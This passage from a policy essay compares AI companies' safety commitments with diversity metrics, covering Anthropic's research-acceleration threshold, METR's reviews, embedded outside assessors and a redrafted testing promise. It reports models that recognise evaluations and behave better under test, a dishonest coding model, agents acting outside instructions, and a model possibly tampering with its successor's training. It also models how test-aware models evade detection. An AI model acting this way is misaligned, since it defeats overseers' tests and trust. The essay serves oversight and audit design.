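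The policy mentions both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help. A strict reader who uses the first comparison would say that Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling. Another reader would note that automation need only account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily qualifies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

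Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to go public and revised the relevant paragraph of its prospectus twice. The dates below come from Zinner and METR.

| 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", as of 15 July |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
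| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its two reviews |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. Anthropic told investors that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

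An expectation is a sensible trigger because a company that waits for benchmarks will act late. Benchmarks show how fast research was going when a model was built. If research moved at double speed, the 118 days from 15 July to 10 November would contain nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not let METR publish some material, including the forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not say which models it refers to, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. It is also unclear which way the company's interests would have pushed it, since AI that builds better AI is both a danger and a selling point to investors.

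Anthropic replied to METR partly through its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote on X that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Helping other laboratories go faster is a safety concern as well as a business one if the race is already too fast. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and did not endorse the reasoning.

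When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it did not have to stop anything. Under the current policy, it plans to record its critical AI development work and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to do ambitious security research, and to test its models more systematically for misalignment. Stricter measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The lack of a required pause may be part of why it made the declaration. Karnofsky had complained that the old policy made the consequences of admitting that a model was dangerous too severe. Without the pause, the company can be more candid because the consequences are milder, but an admission also achieves less. One case can't establish that the change made Anthropic more candid, especially as METR's reviews had appeared only five days earlier.

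### Safety tests as proxies

All these thresholds depend on tests, and a test score can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared dozens of models on tests of general ability and on benchmarks that researchers used to measure safety. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety.

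In a hypothetical example, a company's old model scores 60 for ability and 70 for safety, and its new one scores 80 and 85. If other companies' models typically gain 15 points of safety for every 20 points of ability, the new model is as safe as its ability would predict, and the benchmark shows no additional effect from the company's safety team. The gain may still be worth having, because a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes does less harm, but it isn't evidence that the company kept a promise to work on safety. The models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks may separate safety from ability better.

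A company can also aim for a score that meets its limit. After the coding model that lied too often, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same benchmark, just under the company's limit of 50%. That may be a coincidence. Even so, under this limit a model at 49% is fit for release and a model at 51% is too dishonest, although no user could tell them apart.

AI adds a complication that none of the diversity metrics had, because the model being measured may detect the measurement. In Campbell's example, a police officer could delay the paperwork, but the crime figures themselves did not change because an auditor was present. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that publishing more no longer solves the problem once they do. Anthropic's August assessment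 lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

Tests by outsiders remove one source of error, since the company doesn't choose the questions, but they still measure safety only indirectly. An agent that cheats on a coding task is untrustworthy, but it isn't necessarily more likely to help someone build a weapon. An agent that recognises an outsider's test might also behave better in it than in actual use. Once a test is public, companies have a reason to train their models on situations that resemble it.

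### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments have produced practices that no law required at the time. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, more than two years before California's law on safety frameworks took effect. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a US government institute direct access to their models for testing. Some companies have since let outside assessors work inside the company.

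METR's 2026 review of Anthropic went further than most regulators could have demanded. Between August and October, METR interviewed staff and received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training figures. This was more access than it had expected. METR kept control of its conclusions and published some that were unwelcome to Anthropic. The 1.97 figure would not be public if Anthropic had refused the review.

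Companies have also disclosed their own failures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this 11-month lapse in its August risk report. A company that cared only about appearing to comply would have had good reason to leave it out.

Flexibility is another argument. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards, so he sees it as a strength of the California law that companies decide what their frameworks contain. The laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice all build on frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. It is hard to see what these rules would have required without those earlier frameworks.

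It is less certain how much of this the promises caused. The companies with the highest White House scores were mostly early signatories and members of the industry's safety association, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that already planned to test its models could promise to do so without changing its plans. American companies that set diversity targets had likewise been improving before they announced them.

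The practices also last only as long as the company wants them to. Anthropic could refuse any of METR's requests and remove anything it chose from the evidence. Its policy lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and found voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but included them because they are what currently governs the most capable systems.

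## Writing AI safety commitments that paperwork alone cannot meet

Some AI safety promises have failed in ways familiar to employers. For example, xAI exempted a coding model from the company's own honesty limit. The diversity cases may therefore help companies and lawmakers write better safety promises, but AI differs from hiring in ways that limit the lessons.

### Where the comparison breaks down

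A company can count its managers every year, and an employer that discriminates goes on harming people, so the evidence builds up. A severe AI accident might happen once in decades, or for the first time next month, and years without one are weak evidence of safety. If every company ran the same risk *p* of a severe accident each year, independently of the others, then

chance of no accident in *n* company-years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

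Ten companies with three clean years each give 30 clean company-years. If each company had a 9.5% chance of an incident every year, all 30 would still be clean about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, then, this record can't rule out a yearly risk of almost one in ten at each company. It is even weaker evidence about next year's models, which will be more capable.

So AI companies can't simply follow the advice to measure outcomes instead of activities. Smaller failures are more common, and companies can count them. Syzov (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* that a case of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. But the count depends on how hard a company looks. A laboratory with good monitoring will report more incidents than a careless one, so a target to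 reduce reported incidents would reward the careless one.

AI models, unlike headcounts, may also behave differently when they detect a test. Rost contrasts this with ordinary secrecy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Rost argues that even full access to a recent AI model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. These are one analyst's hypotheses. Still, an outsider who can see inside an AI company also needs evidence of how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, such as logs of its everyday work.

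AI safety reports also need updating more often than diversity reports. Women's share of board seats typically moves by a point or two a year, so an annual report is enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic reported in August that it was below its research threshold, then declared in November that it had met it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

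The lessons from diversity metrics that apply best to AI safety are about how companies behave, since managers at an AI laboratory have much the same reasons as managers at a bank to pick an easy test or drop an awkward promise. Six choices in how a company or a legislature writes a commitment can make both harder to do.

### Record what the tests changed

AI companies like to report activity metrics, such as how many tests they ran and how many experts attacked their models. More than 14,000 New York police officers took a course on bias without any detectable change in whom they arrested, and a laboratory could likewise run thousands of tests without changing its plans. Nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen, so the closest thing to safety that can be counted is what a company decides. For each model, the company can publish whether the test results led it to delay the release,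 add a safeguard, restrict who could use the model, or do nothing.

According to one lawsuit, football teams have interviewed coaches for jobs they had already filled. An AI company could similarly test a model after setting the launch date and briefing customers. To guard against this, it can write down, before seeing any results, which ones would change its plans, and give a dated copy to an outsider.

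Publishing a list of near misses may help attackers and embarrass the company. The number of decisions changed by safety tests is also hard to interpret. A laboratory whose tests never change a decision may be ignoring the results, or it may have dealt with the dangers during training. If it had to reach a target number of changed decisions, it could do so by delaying a few minor releases. So it makes sense to publish the decisions and the criteria without setting a target number.

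### Don't let the company choose the scope

Norwegian companies could avoid the board quota by changing their legal form, and New York employers can decide for themselves that they need no bias audit.

An AI company's commitment to test models "before release" leaves a large gap, because the company can meet it without testing them during earlier development or internal use. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own systems attacked an AI startup in the summer of 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

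Lawmakers have tried to set the scope by the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Computing power is fairly easy to check, but it measures a model's size, and a company can sometimes add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by ability, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. This standard is closer to the risk and rises automatically as models improve, but it requires someone to measure the models' abilities.

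The comparison must also have a fixed starting point. Suppose a company promises to retest whenever a new model gains ten points on some index, and then releases five updates that gain nine points each. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to test, even though the last model scores 45 points higher than the original. If it compares each update with the last model it tested, the second update is 18 points ahead and triggers a test.

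Broad rules make companies spend money testing harmless models. A company can also fairly object that it understands its own models better than whoever wrote the rule. It could get exemptions, as long as someone outside the company grants them and publishes a list. Researchers could then count the exemptions, as they counted the companies that left the scope of Norway's rule.

### Give the measuring to an outsider with inside access

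Outside checks can be shallow. State auditors found at least 17 possible problems where New York City's own department had found one. Reviews of federal contractors seem to have lost their effect once contractors could pass by having a complete file.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The update requires evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which excludes anyone who holds shares in the company. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to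 Syzov, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI named its assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all research groups that test AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside them. The published terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Size and length | Subject | What the company can keep out of the public report |
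|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
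| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

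OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo and Transluce still matter. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish what it finds there, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

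In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such conversations could expose a sham, since the best evidence in the football lawsuit was a text message sent by mistake. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

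Anthropic's terms also have a weakness. The terms of METR's November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it used them to remove most of the key evidence. The newer terms limit redactions to set categories, but one of these, model architecture, could cover some of the same material. The amount of evidence in METR's next report will be a fair test of the newer terms.

Assessments with inside access also need staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. That is a small amount of work for Anthropic but a lot for METR, a nonprofit that took no payment. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Refusing payment protects independence,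 but it means the scale of the assessments depends on donors.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the whole idea is misconceived. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably oblige METR to withdraw, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. The article appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's November reports were unflattering, so its ties have not silenced it. Stricter conflict rules and more money could deal with the first two complaints. The third is harder to fix because a company can dismiss an inspector it invited, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

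OpenAI also shaped the checks before it chose who would carry them out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but within one training run agreed by both sides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, the arrangements "may not amount to much".

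### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that the public can tell a quick check from a deep one.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
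| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic looks as deep as AAL-2 because it included staff interviews and internal training data, but it covered only one risk. Transluce's six weeks of work on one set of tests looks closer to AAL-1.

The levels could easily become the next proxy. They grade how thorough an audit was, so a company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit that had found serious faults, just as an employer can advertise that all its managers took a course. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures, and they want standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body that audits the auditors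 and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, though the paper notes that not every contributor endorses every claim.

### Name the person who answers for it

In American workplaces, diversity managers had a better record than diversity training, apparently because they asked colleagues to explain particular choices. An AI company could similarly name an executive who signs and gives reasons for each decision to use or release a model, and who doesn't earn a bonus for launching products.

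Such a requirement is easy to meet on paper. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, a year to add one director who didn't also sit on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Two of its 11 directors are now separate from the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, argues that the appointment met the minimum but not the intent. The agreement required only one such director, so the fault lies largely in the wording. The nine shared directors can outvote the other two on everything. If certain decisions had needed the separate directors' consent, two might have been enough.

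A safety executive works for the company and may become a rubber stamp or a scapegoat. The executive also answers for the safety figures and so has a reason to improve them on paper, as did the diversity managers whose success researchers measured by managers' job titles. It helps if the assessor holds the records and the executive can't dismiss the assessor.

### Attach the penalty to hiding a danger

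Norwegian companies met their quota under threat of dissolution, while American contractors usually missed their goals, and the government rarely punished them. Penalties matter, but a harsh one can distort the measurement, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's former commitment to pause.

Commitments therefore work better when they put the heavy penalty on skipping a test, misreporting a result or missing a deadline. A dangerous result should still have a consequence, or testing achieves nothing, but it should be one the company can bear. For example, the company could keep the model away from most of its own staff until a safeguard works.

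The law now provides some penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

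These are very different sums. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is 0.005% of revenue. What matters to a company that is tempted to cut corners is roughly

expected penalty = size of the penalty × chance that someone finds out

If a company has a 10% chance of being fined $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which is trivial next to the revenue from launching a leading model a week earlier. Regulators can raise that chance much more easily than legislators can raise the fine, for example by placing assessors inside the company.

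California's approach also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because the state punishes a company for breaking its own. Gallagher complained that the framework Anthropic wrote for the state was vague. Wells Fargo's settlement with its investors suggests that the law on misleading shareholders could also be used to enforce commitments. Anthropic made its frankest public statement about its research threshold in a prospectus, where misleading investors is illegal, though METR's reviews had just appeared and may also have prompted it.

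### Give notice and reasons before the terms change

American companies dropped diversity targets quickly after 2023, and often the only sign was a missing paragraph in the next annual report. Changes to AI companies' safety frameworks are easier to follow when the companies publish marked-up copies, as Anthropic does. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which creates a record, but only after the change has been made.

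Advance notice would give staff, customers and regulators time to object. American medical regulation offers a model. Software in medical devices can change after approval, and Rost describes a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the maker and regulator agree beforehand on what the maker may change. Rost rates the regulator's accountability as strong, partly because the regulator can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it.

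AI changes quickly, and a waiting period would force a company to keep running a test after discovering that it is useless. The company could avoid most of this problem by tightening rules immediately and waiting only before loosening them. Companies and outsiders would sometimes disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, for instance when a new test replaces an old one. Notice also doesn't prevent a change. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause if it had announced the decision two months ahead.

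### Rewriting one promise

A typical promise might read "We will test models for dangerous capabilities before release." A company could keep that promise to the letter without making anybody safer.

| Words | How a company could keep them without effect |
|---|---|
| "We" | The team that built the model, and wants to launch it, does the testing |
| "will test" | It runs easy tests, or surveys its own staff, and ignores the results |
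| "models" | It calls the new model an update, or decides that a coding model doesn't count |
| "dangerous capabilities" | It leaves out abilities that it can't measure |
| "before release" | It tests the night before the launch, after months of internal use |

The promise also lets the company keep the results secret and withdraw the promise the next day. The survey comes from a real case. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees.

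A rewritten version could look like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. The commitment covers any model that scores ten points higher on a named public index than the last model tested, or that took more computing power to train, and any model still in use six months after its last test. Only the assessor can grant an exemption, and it publishes each one.
2. An independent assessor chooses and runs the tests. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and one subject that the assessor picks and keeps to itself until testing starts.
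3. The assessor gets the model with its safeguards removed, the logs of its training and everyday use, and private conversations with any employee who agrees to talk.
4. The assessor tests the model before anyone outside the development team uses it, and again before release.
5. Before each round of tests, a named executive gives the assessor a dated list of the results that would delay, restrict or stop the model.
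6. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the company treats the model as having it.
7. Within 30 days of each decision, the executive publishes what the company decided and why, and the assessor publishes its findings. The company may remove only information in categories listed here, and the assessor describes what is missing and how much it matters. A regulator gets the full version.
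8. If the company skips any step, it takes the model out of use until it has completed that step. Finding a dangerous ability is not a breach.
9. The company can tighten these rules at once. To loosen one, it publishes the change, its reasons and the assessor's comments 60 days ahead, and the old rule still applies to models already in training.

The requirement about abilities that nobody can rule out is a response to OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The dated list is meant to avoid the sham interview.

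### What could still go wrong

A determined company could get around the new version in several ways. The executive could list only absurd results, such as a model that designs and builds a weapon without human help. The assessor could say publicly that the list is worthless, but couldn't make the company write a better one. The company could also stay just below ten points and train with slightly less computing power, although the six-month rule limits how long this would work.

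A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem. Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous model realises it is being tested, *s* the chance that the tests catch it if it doesn't, and *t* the chance if it does:

chance of detection = (1 − *a*) × *s* + *a* × *t*

If half of dangerous models notice they are being tested, and the tests catch 90% of those that don't notice but only 30% of those that do, the tests will catch 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of dangerous models. The assessor could still honestly report that it had completed every test. Repeating the tests might not help, because a model that noticed the first time will probably notice again. Checking logs of everyday work should help, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there, but a model careful enough to fool a test might also be careful in its work. Treating unmeasured abilities as present helps only if the assessor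 realises its measurements are unreliable.

A written commitment also doesn't ensure independent assessment or enforcement. A company that picks its own assessor can pick another after an unwelcome report. Withdrawing a popular model would cost the company a great deal of money, and no outsider could force it to do so unless the commitment became part of a contract or a law. If a law made the commitment binding, companies would have a reason to sign something weaker, as California's law shows.

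Brundage and colleagues point out that audits that only some companies accept can put the responsible ones at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the rest. A voluntary promise with these terms might slow the most careful laboratory and have no effect on the others. Only rules that apply to everyone would work for companies that would never sign.

### Do strict rules discourage candour?

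Some people who want AI companies to be careful would still reject the rewritten promise. Staff given a long list of clauses may check only for the problems it covers. Lawyers may also take over the process. An engineer who finds a problem that could take a product off the market has a reason to mention it in conversation instead of in writing.

According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, METR acknowledged in a preliminary proposal that requiring developers to disclose risks could lead them to avoid discovering those risks. It suggested letting companies share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Evidence on executive pay also suggests that written commitments have limits, since written targets did better than a board's judgement only for aims that companies could measure exactly. Much of AI safety still can't be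 measured that way.

Loose promises have a poor record too. They left companies free to be candid, and the results were mixed. Anthropic was candid about its bioweapon filters but not about how close it was to its research threshold, and OpenAI put the admission about its safeguards on page 29. Companies that reveal their own mistakes deserve lighter treatment than companies that get caught, so the clause about skipped steps should let a company that reports its own lapse within a few days keep the model running while it catches up. A company could then skip a step on purpose and report it promptly, so the exception should apply only once a year.
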